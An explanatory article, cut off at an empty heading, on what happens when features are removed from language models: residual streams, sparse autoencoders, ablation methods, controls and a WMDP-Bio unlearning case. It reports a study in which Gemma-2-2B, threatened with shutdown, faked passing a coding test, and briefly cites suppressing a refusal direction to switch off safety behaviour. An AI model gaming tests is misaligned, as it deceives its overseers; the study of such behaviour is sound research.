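# What happens when one feature is removed from a language model: replacement behaviours and distributed representations

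## Features, the residual stream and the ways to remove a feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To make this prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They have found that a single direction among the activations is often associated with a single concept or behaviour, such as French text, a gloomy tone or the Golden Gate Bridge. They call such a direction a feature. They can delete a feature by changing the activations partway through the computation, then let the computation continue without it.

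Removing a feature often leads to a replacement behaviour, where the model does something different instead of just losing one quality and producing otherwise bland output. For example, it may confidently give another answer when the feature behind its original answer is removed, or write in a different but equally recognisable manner when the feature behind the original manner is removed. The output alone doesn't establish that the model used another route, nor does it establish the separate claim that the original behaviour never came from a single feature.

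### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector: 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and many thousands in large models. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the notation of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with $h^{(\ell)}$ for the vector on entering layer $\ell$:

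$$h^{(\ell+1/2)} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell+1/2)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell+1/2)})$$

(The attention part also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.) So at any depth, the vector is the original token embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Layers pass results to one another through it, and it does no processing itself. After the last layer, one more linear map turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the model's probabilities.

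Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can easily remove what one component wrote by subtracting it. However, information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, and attention may already have copied it to other token positions. Deleting a feature at one layer and one position therefore does not delete it from the whole model, so any claim about a removal has to specify the layer and positions.

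### Concepts as directions

Why should a concept be a direction at all? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when the activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. A classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near "queen". The theoretical argument is that networks consist mostly of linear operations such as dot products, and a later layer can use a dot product to pick out a feature from such a sum.

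The idea that this holds for language models in general is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral in several other models. The weak version has plenty of support, but almost nothing could refute it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false, but that many concepts do strengthen and weaken fairly steadily along a direction over some useful range.

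Deleting one axis of a circular feature damages the concept without removing it. The circle of days collapses to a line, so days that differed mainly along the deleted axis become hard to tell apart, while the others stay distinct.

A further complication is space. A vector of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of human language presumably needs more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on-or-off features in a single number:

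$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

A positive $h$ means that feature 1 is on, and a negative $h$ means that feature 2 is on. The scheme fails only when both features are on and cancel each other. If each is on for 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, both are on for one input in 10,000. At that rate, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. A purely linear decoder recovers at most 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

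Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on artificial sparse data. The networks learned an opposed arrangement, in which one feature's direction is exactly the negative of another's, and then other geometries as they represented more features. The researchers say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real models. If some of it does, subtracting one feature can amount to adding another, which is one of several ways a removal might itself produce a new behaviour.

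### Sparse autoencoders

The features of a trained model come without labels, and researchers have to estimate them. The tool behind many of the experiments is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the two halves, here with $h$ for the activation:

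$$a(h) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $a$, in which the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and keeps the rest positive. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from that list. In its common form, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation:

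$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ buys a shorter list of active entries and pays for it with a worse reconstruction.

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. Latent $i$ has an activation $a_i$, which changes from token to token, and a fixed direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Writing $e$ for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the activation splits exactly into

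$$h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i a_i d_i + e$$

and the contribution of one latent is the single term $a_i d_i$. A latent is only a candidate for a feature: the dictionary may split one concept over several latents, for instance. The error $e$ is not small either. For the SAE that Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used on Google's Gemma-2-9B model, with 16,384 latents, the normalised squared error was 0.21. An experimenter who edits one latent and then feeds the decoder's output back into the model, as Arad and colleagues do, has replaced $h$ by an approximation and lost $e$ as well. Tiwari and colleagues subtract the latent's contribution from the original activation, which leaves $e$ in place. The formulas below follow that second practice.

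### Six ways to take a feature out

"Removing a feature" can refer to several operations, which have different effects at the same token. Suppose a latent's activation is 6 at one token and 0 at another. Its average over a large body of text is 1, its maximum is 10, and its value on a comparison prompt is 2. The last two columns of the table give the total amount of $d_i$ that the latent and the edit contribute to the activation.

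| Intervention | New activation | Where the latent was at 6 | Where it was at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $h - a_i d_i$ | 0 | 0, no change |
| Mean ablation (average $\bar a_i$) | $h + (\bar a_i - a_i)\, d_i$ | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation to another prompt's value $a_i^*$ | $h + (a_i^* - a_i)\, d_i$ | 2 | 2 |
| Projection (unit vector $\hat d_i$ along $d_i$) | $h - (\hat d_i \cdot h)\, \hat d_i$ | nothing along $d_i$ from any source | nothing along $d_i$ from any source |
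| Negative clamping to $-c$, with $c = 5$ | $h - (a_i + c)\, d_i$ if $a_i > 0$, otherwise $h$ | −5 | 0, no change |
| Negative steering by $s$ times the peak $m_i$, with $s = 2$ | $h - s\, m_i\, d_i$ | −14 | −20 |

Only zero ablation and negative clamping are limited to tokens where the latent is active. Mean ablation adds a little of the feature to tokens that had none. Ablation to another prompt's value, also called patching, leaves a token unchanged only if the latent has the same value there in both prompts. Its advantage is that it can isolate the effect of a specific difference between prompts. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) builds pairs of prompts that differ only in the names of two people, so any change after the swap comes from the names.

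Negative steering changes every token it touches by the same amount. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, use it on Gemma-3-4B with the values in the last row, twice the peak activation at all token positions. They chose such strong settings to make the effect easy to judge. However, a latent's activation never falls below zero in an ordinary run, so a value of −14 or −20, or the −5 used in clamping, goes beyond removing the feature and adds something the latent never contributes on its own. A new behaviour that appears at those values but not under zero ablation may come from that addition.

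Projection differs from zero ablation in a less obvious way. With directions of unit length, the component of the activation along $d_i$ is

$$d_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j) + d_i \cdot (b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e)$$

Zero ablation deletes only the first term, while projection deletes the whole sum, including what overlapping features contribute. Three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show the difference. If features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, zero ablation of feature 1 leaves $w_2$, which still has a component of −½ along $w_1$. Projection removes that component too, which lowers the readout of feature 2 to ¾, compared with 1 after zero ablation. Projection therefore removes the direction more thoroughly, but it is less selective because it also changes the readouts of overlapping features.

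### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

After an edit removes one feature, a model may produce something else in place of the behaviour a prompt calls for. Both the replacement and the mechanism inside the model that produces it depend on the role the feature played before the edit.

A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour on prompts that do not call for it. It is necessary if the behaviour fails without it on prompts that do. Steering demonstrations usually concern sufficiency. In the best-known one, recounted by Lee and colleagues, turning up a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the bridge. This does not show that the model would be unable to mention the bridge without the feature.

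In Munigety's experiment, a feature contributes to a behaviour without being necessary for it. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. GPT-2 small got every test prompt right, with an average lead of 3.73 logits over the wrong name. Munigety used an SAE to find latents that respond very selectively to single names. Ablating one of these latents caused a drop of 0.7 logits, consistent with the name it responded to, so the latents do contribute. But with fifteen of them ablated at once, the model was still right on 98 per cent of prompts. It helps explain this result that the fifteen latents accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activation, against 99.7 per cent for the full SAE, so most of the signal remained. The evidence comes from one small model on one narrow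 task, in a preprint by an independent researcher.

### What a neutral output would be

We can call an output a replacement only if we have an idea of what the output would look like with nothing in the feature's place, and this differs from one behaviour to another.

A neutral result is fairly easy to define for a multiple-choice question. The model has no preference, so it gives each of four options a probability of about 25 per cent, or each of the other three a third if the edit rules out only the original answer. In a replacement, one particular wrong option clearly wins. With two options, neutral is a logit gap near zero. Tiwari and colleagues instructed their model to answer factual statements incorrectly with "True" or "False", and then ablated sixteen latents. On 800 statements, 86 answers went from True to False and 4 went the other way. The average gap between the two answers stayed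 between 1.7 and 2.8 logits for every number of latents they tried, so the result was not neutral. Their explanation is that the latents carried evidence for "True", and in a forced choice, weakening one answer favours the other.

Language has no neutral midpoint, because every sentence is in some language. The nearest thing to neutral is the mix of languages the same model produces when the prompt leaves the choice open. If the model was trained mostly on English text, that mix will be mostly English, so a switch from French to English is weaker evidence of anything unusual than a switch from French to German. Tone is easier to judge because there is a plain register between cheerful and gloomy, and raters can place a text on that scale. An output that goes past plain to the opposite tone, or takes on some third tone, counts as a replacement.

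Persona is hard to classify because developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant by default, so the assistant is both the baseline and a character with its own habits. The sensible rule is to judge the behaviour against the prompt. If a user asks for a story and the model interrupts it to comment on the writing as the assistant, that is a replacement behaviour, even though the assistant is the default persona.

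In all four cases, damage to the model can be mistaken for a replacement behaviour. Arad and colleagues found that steering Gemma-2 too strongly with a "hair" latent made it repeat the word "hair" over and over. Researchers therefore usually check that the output is still coherent and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random latents.

### Replacement and rerouting

A replacement behaviour can be identified by reading the model's outputs. Rerouting, in the strict sense, means that other features or components carry more of the original behaviour after the removal than they did before. Let $c_j$ be the contribution of component $j$ to the behaviour, measured for instance in logits, and let $c_j'$ be its contribution after the edit. Rerouting requires $c_j' > c_j$ for some component that the experimenter did not edit, so showing it takes measurements inside the model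 in both the original and the edited run.

Replacement and rerouting can each occur without the other. A replacement can appear without rerouting if removing the model's first choice lets its second choice surface. Complete rerouting would leave the behaviour unchanged, so it would be invisible from outside. A behaviour can also survive through redundancy, where other features were already contributing enough to sustain it and continue as before. The 98 per cent in Munigety's experiment, taken alone, fits redundancy and rerouting equally well.

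### A few controlling features, or many

One view is that a few features control a behaviour, and the researcher's job is to find them. The best evidence comes from refusal. Munigety cites work in which suppressing a single direction switched off safety behaviour in chat models, and he takes this to mean that safety training can leave a single causal bottleneck. Tiwari and colleagues' result partly supports this view. Sixteen well-chosen latents out of 16,384 flipped 13 per cent of the answers and 54 flipped 27 per cent, while random latents flipped about 1 per cent. On this view, if a removal fails or produces an odd replacement, that suggests the researcher picked the wrong feature.

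On the other view, any rich behaviour depends on many features together, and no single one is necessary. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for latents whose activity rises with how story-like a text is. They found 695 in GPT-2 small, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B, well under 1 per cent of the latents in each model. Ablating the whole set harmed predictions more on more story-like text, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.86 across the three models. For random sets of the same size, the correlation was close to zero.

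Liu and colleagues selected every latent whose activity correlated with story-likeness at 0.5 or above. They ablated these latents only as sets, partly because testing them one by one would have taken too much computation. Their counts, in the thousands, therefore don't show how many latents would have to be removed before the models stopped telling stories, and that number could be far smaller.

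The two camps are also counting different things. A direction in the residual stream, of the kind that the refusal work suppressed, can be a weighted sum of hundreds of SAE latents:

$$v = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + c_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Projecting out $v$ is a single edit that changes the contribution of every latent not orthogonal to $v$. A behaviour can therefore both depend on a single direction and be spread over many latents. Whether it has "one feature" depends on whether the experimenter removed the direction or individual latents.

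## Why another behaviour can appear

The type of edit affects which behaviour appears afterwards, as well as how many features the original behaviour seems to have. At least six mechanisms could put a replacement behaviour in the output:

- A runner-up was already present, and it wins once the leading behaviour is weaker.
- Reversing a direction pushes the activation towards whatever lies opposite.
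- Later components respond to the change.
- Other latents carry the same concept, so part of it survives.
- The model derives the concept again from other token positions.
- The intervention damages the activation, and the output reflects the damage.

Only later components and other token positions can produce rerouting in the strict sense.

### Three edits with three different winners

Simple arithmetic can produce both a runner-up and an opposite. Take an invented model whose activation has just two numbers, with one direction for each of three behaviours:

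$$a = (0.6, -0.8), \qquad b = (1, 0), \qquad c = (0, 1)$$

All three have length 1. Direction $a$ partly agrees with $b$ (their dot product is 0.6) and mostly opposes $c$ (−0.8). The activation is $x = 6a + 4b = (7.6, -4.8)$, so behaviour A is present at strength 6, B at strength 4, and C not at all. Each behaviour's score is the dot product of the activation with its direction, and a neutral output always scores 3. The softmax function turns the scores $s_i$ into probabilities:

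$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The table gives each score with its probability in brackets.

| Edit | New activation | A | B | C | Neutral | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7.6, −4.8) | 8.4 (68.8%) | 7.6 (30.9%) | −4.8 (under 0.001%) | 3 (0.3%) | A |
| Subtract $6a$ | (4, 0) | 2.4 (12.7%) | 4 (63.0%) | 0 (1.2%) | 3 (23.2%) | B |
| Project out $a$ | (2.56, 1.92) | 0 (2.4%) | 2.56 (31.7%) | 1.92 (16.7%) | 3 (49.2%) | Neutral |
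| Clamp the coefficient of $a$ to −6 | (0.4, 4.8) | −3.6 (0.02%) | 0.4 (1.0%) | 4.8 (84.9%) | 3 (14.0%) | C |

After the subtraction, B has the highest score. Its score fell from 7.6 to 4, but A's fell further. Projection also removes the 2.4 that the overlapping $4b$ contributes to A's score, which lowers B's score below neutral. Clamping gives C the highest score, although the original activation contained no C, because the vector $-6a$ points mostly in C's direction.

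All three edits lie on one line. If $t$ is the coefficient of $a$, the activation is $ta + 4b$ and the scores are

$$s_A = t + 2.4, \qquad s_B = 0.6t + 4, \qquad s_C = -0.8t, \qquad s_{\text{neutral}} = 3$$

A wins when $t$ is above 4, B between about −1.67 and 4, neutral between −3.75 and about −1.67, and C below −3.75. Subtraction sets $t$ to 0, so B wins. Projection sets it to −2.4, so neutral wins, and clamping sets it to −6, so C wins. A researcher who tried only one of these edits would report a runner-up, a clean removal or a reversal, depending on the edit, even though the feature and model are the same. The numbers were chosen to give each edit a different winner, and the example leaves out any processing after the edit, but it shows that the type of intervention alone can determine the result.

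### Runners-up and opposites

A researcher could have predicted B's win from the scores before the edit, and the same test works on a real model. If the replacement appears because it was already the runner-up, it should rank high before the edit, and the components that support it should contribute no more afterwards. This is easy to check on a multiple-choice question, where every option has a logit. Open-ended text has no fixed list of options, so the nearest equivalent is to sample many continuations from the unedited model and count how many already show the replacement. If none of a thousand samples show it, a runner-up is a poor explanation.

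In the clearest case, an opposite behaviour does not appear under zero ablation, appears once the coefficient is far enough below zero, and strengthens as the coefficient falls further. The directions for the original behaviour and its opposite should also have a clearly negative cosine, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a toy network that represents 32 artificial features in 8 dimensions. The network learned almost exactly opposite directions for features 1 and 8 (cosine −0.9998), and an SAE trained on its activations used a single latent for both. The encoder outputs no negative values, so this latent was active whenever feature 1 was present alone and never when feature 8 was present alone. Ablating the latent had no effect on feature 8, but forcing it to a negative value raised feature 8's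 output about 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. Bal found the same pattern in all five such cases across two SAEs, though all of them came from one training run.

The evidence from real models is more limited. Bal also compared 83 hand-written concepts with a published SAE for GPT-2 small. One latent was the closest match for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with a positive sign for some and a negative sign for others. Opposed features could cause this, but so could rough estimates of the concept directions.

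The edit itself can create the appearance of a replacement behaviour. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a forum study of Gemma-2-2B, trained one direction to detect hedging and another to detect rationalisation. The two directions had a cosine of −0.91, so subtracting one unit of the hedging direction adds 0.91 units along the rationalisation direction. The edit therefore builds in most of the apparent substitution, which the study had at first attributed to the model. It is also uncertain whether any substitution occurred, because the two language models that judged the replies barely agreed on which ones hedged or rationalised.

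### When other parts of the model are involved

Some later components restore part of what an edit removed, which is called self-repair. Others normally oppose the original signal and oppose it less after the edit. Still others may strengthen the replacement behaviour.

Components that normally read the deleted feature will write less when it is gone, but this is an ordinary effect of the removal, not a response of this kind. A response shows up as a larger contribution from an unedited component. To test whether such components produced the replacement behaviour, the researcher can repeat the edit while holding only them at their outputs from the unedited run. If the replacement disappears, their response produced it. If the replacement was simply the next most likely behaviour, it will still appear. The larger contributions are evidence of rerouting only if they support the *original* behaviour.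 If they support the replacement, they show that the model responded to the edit, but not that it was producing the original behaviour by another route.

A zero ablation does not change the activations of other latents at the same layer and token, because the encoder computed them from the unedited vector. Their terms also stay in the sum, so they can preserve part of the concept through redundancy. Suppose a model has separate latents for fairy tales, dialogue and past-tense narration. Deleting the fairy-tale latent leaves dialogue and narration, and a reader may well classify the result as a new behaviour. To confirm redundancy, a researcher would check that the remaining latents were already active in the clean run, then ablate all of them together and see whether the remaining behaviour also disappears.

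An SAE can make these extra latents hard to find. Bal discusses earlier work on absorption, where a general latent stays at zero on inputs that clearly contain its concept because a more specific latent accounts for the activation.

The concept can also come back through attention. If a researcher deletes a French feature at the last token of a prompt, the earlier tokens still contain French words, and attention heads in later layers can copy that information to the last token. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, guard against this by editing every token at the output of one layer, so that nothing bypasses the edit through the residual stream. Later layers might still recompute the concept from features that the edit did not change, such as the identities of individual words. A stricter test therefore repeats the edit at every later layer.

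If the behaviour survives when the feature is removed at one token but not when it is removed at every token, the other positions were supplying the information behind it. Comparing the edited run with the unedited run then distinguishes redundancy from rerouting, because the attention heads copy more of that information after the edit only in rerouting.

### Damage to the activation

An edit can leave the activation in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$. A point with the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point and the vertical coordinate of its topmost point lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate is normal on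 its own.

Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention all moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because the later weights $W$ map them to zero. If $Wv = 0$, then adding the shift $v$ to an activation $h$ has no effect, since $W(h + v) = Wh$. Other shifts can activate hidden pathways, which ordinary inputs never use. The output may then look like a sensible replacement even though the mechanism that produced it plays no part in the model's normal operation.

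In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect when an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed off on every benchmark prompt, so the researchers knew which interventions had depended on them. An obvious check is to measure how far the edited activation is from the nearest natural one. On a pronoun task, this check did worse than chance, because interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than interventions that succeeded properly.

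Looking downstream worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention with the later neurons restricted to their range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

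Hidden pathways may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on a grammar task, but only among interventions that an optimiser had trained without being allowed to use the main causal directions. All these experiments changed one answer into another, so applying the numbers to feature removal is an extrapolation. The downstream test is easy to apply to feature removal. If a replacement behaviour vanishes when later neurons have to stay in their natural range, damage is the likely explanation.

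### Why zero need not be neutral

One simple way to remove a component is to set its output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components. There is no reason to expect it to be a resting state, and an attention head may never output exactly zero during training.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of an ablation: deletion, which removes information about the prompt, and spoofing, which inserts false information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or in a way that never occurred in training. To estimate how much harm each effect does, they looked for the constant value that harms the model least when it replaces a component's output, and counted any further harm from other methods as spoofing. On the name-completion task that Munigety also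 used, the best constant for the median component of GPT-2 small did 11 per cent of the harm of zero ablation and 33 per cent of the harm of mean ablation.

By this measure, most of the effect that zero ablation detects in a typical component is spoofing. However, replacing the component with the best constant may make it look less important than it is. The optimiser fits the constant to the task, so the constant can supply whatever all the prompts have in common.

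Mean ablation can also leave a feature largely in place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a French feature is about equally strong on every French prompt, and the researcher averages only over French prompts, mean ablation will remove almost nothing. In the two-dimensional example, replacing the coefficient 6 with an average of 5 leaves A ahead of B by 7.4 to 7. To avoid this, the average needs to include text without the behaviour.

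In a spare-time experiment on Gemma-2-2B, described in a forum post, zero-ablation and mean-ablation gave opposite results. The author wanted to know which attention head drives an SAE latent that responds to repeated words. Setting the output of one head in layer 12 to zero cut the latent's activation by 57 per cent, but replacing that output with its average raised the activation by 7 per cent. The author had begun drafting a write-up that identified this head as the source, but abandoned the claim.

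The proposed explanation, that zero is an unnatural value for the head's output, is plausible. But the average came from the same word-copying prompts, so it may have preserved a steady contribution that the head actually makes. The experiment can't show which ablation gave the better answer. It covers one latent in one layer of one small model, uses artificial sequences, and doesn't include a test that swaps in the head's output from another prompt. It also measures the latent's activation, not a replacement behaviour.

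Zero and mean ablation often give similar results. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found the same top-ranked component whether the experimenters set outputs to zero, replaced them with an average or swapped them between prompts. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the drops in grammatical accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the first five, the average activations were very close to zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero.

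Zero is easier to justify as a baseline for an SAE latent, which is already zero on most tokens, but the choice of baseline can still matter. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the estimated effect of zero-ablating a latent into one term for its average activation and one for its variation. The variation term was larger in 52 per cent of estimates for GPT-2 but in 17 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, which had only 23 estimates. Mean ablation leaves the average in place, so it could miss much of the effect.

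Projection has a different problem: it assumes that a behaviour is absent when the activation has no component along its direction. Marshall and colleagues object that typical activations are often far from the origin and that the typical level of most behaviours is not "none". They remove the component along a direction $r$ and then put back the amount in a reference activation $v_0$, such as the average over prompts without the behaviour:

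$$v' = v - \mathrm{proj}_r(v) + \mathrm{proj}_r(v_0)$$

In the two-dimensional example, if the reference is $4b$, this correction returns the activation to $4b$, and the result is B rather than the neutral output that plain projection gave. Marshall and colleagues found a larger difference in a version of RWKV, a recurrent language model. Projecting out its refusal direction produced nonsense, while the corrected edit produced coherent text.

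### Controls

The usual check for general disruption is to repeat the edit with random directions of the same size. If they produce the same replacement, the replacement has little to do with the chosen feature. This check is fairly easy to pass, because random directions often do very little. When *Angular Steering* (2025) tried steering in random planes, five of six models changed little or not at all, and the sixth changed erratically. A stronger control uses a direction for a related concept. In one such comparison, *PRISM* (2026) found that the control direction changed behaviour at least as much as the direction under test.

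A null result needs a control too. *PRISM* requires researchers to show first that their procedure can change the behaviour at all, using a direction already known to affect it. Otherwise, an implementation error can be mistaken for a finding. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a correct ablation with one that zeroed values after the layer had mixed its heads. The two ablations identified entirely different heads as the five most important. For SAE edits that feed the decoder's output back into the model, the equivalent check is to run the reconstruction without changing any latent.

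Researchers should also test both adding and removing a feature, which should have opposite effects if the feature promotes the behaviour. A direction labelled as promoting a behaviour may actually suppress it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that, on three of four tasks, a standard steering vector pushed models away from the intended behaviour at most layers.

*Emotion steering moves cheat* found that suppressing a latent and amplifying it both made a model cheat more. The author told Gemma-2-2B that it had failed seven attempts at a coding task and faced shutdown if the eighth failed, and gave it a way to fake a pass. Without any edit, the model cheated in about 26 per cent of runs. The author then edited latent 36789, whose activity helped to predict cheating. Setting it to zero (ablation) raised the cheating rate by about 25 percentage points, and so did forcing it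 high (injection). Either edit alone would have been misleading, because the injection result suggests that the latent causes cheating, while the ablation result suggests that it prevents it.

The author concludes that both edits disrupted the model's deliberation. Cheating might also be lowest at some intermediate level of the latent and rise on either side, and testing two extreme settings can't distinguish the two explanations.

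The result is also fragile because it comes from one small model and one scenario, and the two language models used as judges agreed only moderately on which replies counted as cheating. For comparable tests with 30 to 50 runs per condition, the author estimates a margin of error of 20 to 25 percentage points on the difference between conditions, which is about the size of the effect. The forum's automatic screening rejected the post.

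Trying several strengths would help, because a single setting can miss the change. In the two-dimensional example, a coefficient of −3 gives a neutral output and −5 gives C. Small strengths also help to rule out damage to the model as the cause of the replacement. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* found that typically 1 to 5 per cent of a steering vector's squared length lies along directions that badly disrupt the model. A larger multiplier also enlarges that part, so a replacement that appears only at the highest strengths may have little to do with the concept.

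## Answers replaced by a runner-up: a biology question and a rhyme

One of the earliest cases in which a runner-up may have replaced the original answer after an edit comes from Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They edited SAE latents to try to make a model lose hazardous knowledge, which is known as unlearning. They tested this on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions on biosecurity. Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, answered 44 per cent of them correctly. Some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses, so Farrell and colleagues kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options.

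### A question about bats

One WMDP-Bio question asks what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct answer, option A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure, which makes bats more likely to carry resistant bacteria. Option C says that captive bats catch infections more easily because of their lower resistance to antibiotics, which is wrong because antibiotic resistance is a property of the bacteria, not the bats.

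Farrell and colleagues edited latent 9163, which comes from an SAE halfway up the model (layer 9 of 18) and responds to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. They used negative clamping, which changed the latent only on tokens where it was already active. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, and answer A kept a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to values down to −5 still changed very little. Between −10 and −15, probability shifted from A to answer C, and at about −18 to −20, C's probability was above 0.99. Stronger clamps left the probabilities roughly unchanged.

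The latent was therefore not necessary for the right answer. The switch happened only when the edit added a large negative amount of the feature. The latent peaked at 10.88 in 176,000 tokens of WMDP-Bio text, so a clamp at −20 is nearly twice as far below zero as that peak is above it.

The latent was active mainly on the words of option A, the only option that mentions selective pressure, so the clamp mostly changed how the model represented that option's text. This may have made the model less likely to choose option A without removing any of its knowledge about bats.

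In the simplest version of the runner-up explanation, C's logit stays where it was while A's falls. Farrell and colleagues saw C's logit rise as A's dropped, which suggests that the edit did more than uncover a second choice. But only differences between logits affect the answer, so a rise shared equally by B, C and D would favour none of the three over the others. To tell whether C was the runner-up, we would need to know whether it already led B and D before the edit, which Farrell and colleagues do not discuss.

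C may have been the model's second choice, as it is the second longest of the four options, after A. The longest option is right in 42 per cent of WMDP-Bio questions, and gemma-2b-it answered 39 of its 172 questions correctly in every order of the options even when Farrell and colleagues left the question out of the prompt. If surface cues such as length help the model rank options, they would favour C after A, but this is a guess about one question.

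### Did the model exchange one answer for another?

Farrell and colleagues suggest that unlearning might destroy knowledge, in which case the model should guess, or replace it with new information, in which case the model should give the same wrong answer every time. The probabilities for the bat question look like replacement. To test this, they asked the edited model the question with its answer options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered incorrectly in 19 of them.

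Each option appears under each letter in exactly 6 of the 24 orders, so it is easy to work out what different habits would produce:

| What the edited model does | Right answers out of 24 | What the wrong answers share |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the option about infections | 0 | The same text, under every letter |
| Always picks the same letter | Exactly 6 | The same letter, with different texts |
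| Guesses afresh each time | About 6, give or take 2 | Nothing |

The model still answered correctly in five orders, so the exchange was not complete. That total fits guessing well and nearly fits always picking the same letter. It also fits a partial exchange, in which the model would have picked the infection option in the other 19 orders. Farrell and colleagues name the winning option for only one order, so we can't tell a partial exchange from guessing. Sorting the 19 wrong answers by text and by letter would show which it was.

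A model can also be confident in every order and still have near-chance accuracy, if its answer changes with the order and is right in only about a quarter of them. In the one order with published probabilities, the model was as confident in C as it had been in A.

For other combinations of latent and question, the model answered wrongly in anywhere from 2 to all 24 orders of the options. A model guessing at random would be wrong in all 24 only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the combinations that reached 24 are better candidates for an exchange than the bat question. However, a model that ruled out the right option and picked among the other three would also be wrong every time.

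A model may favour one letter on this kind of test. Farrell and colleagues compared their method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered "A" on 62 per cent of questions, up from 25 per cent. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge could therefore be a tendency to pick the first option.

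### Does the direction matter?

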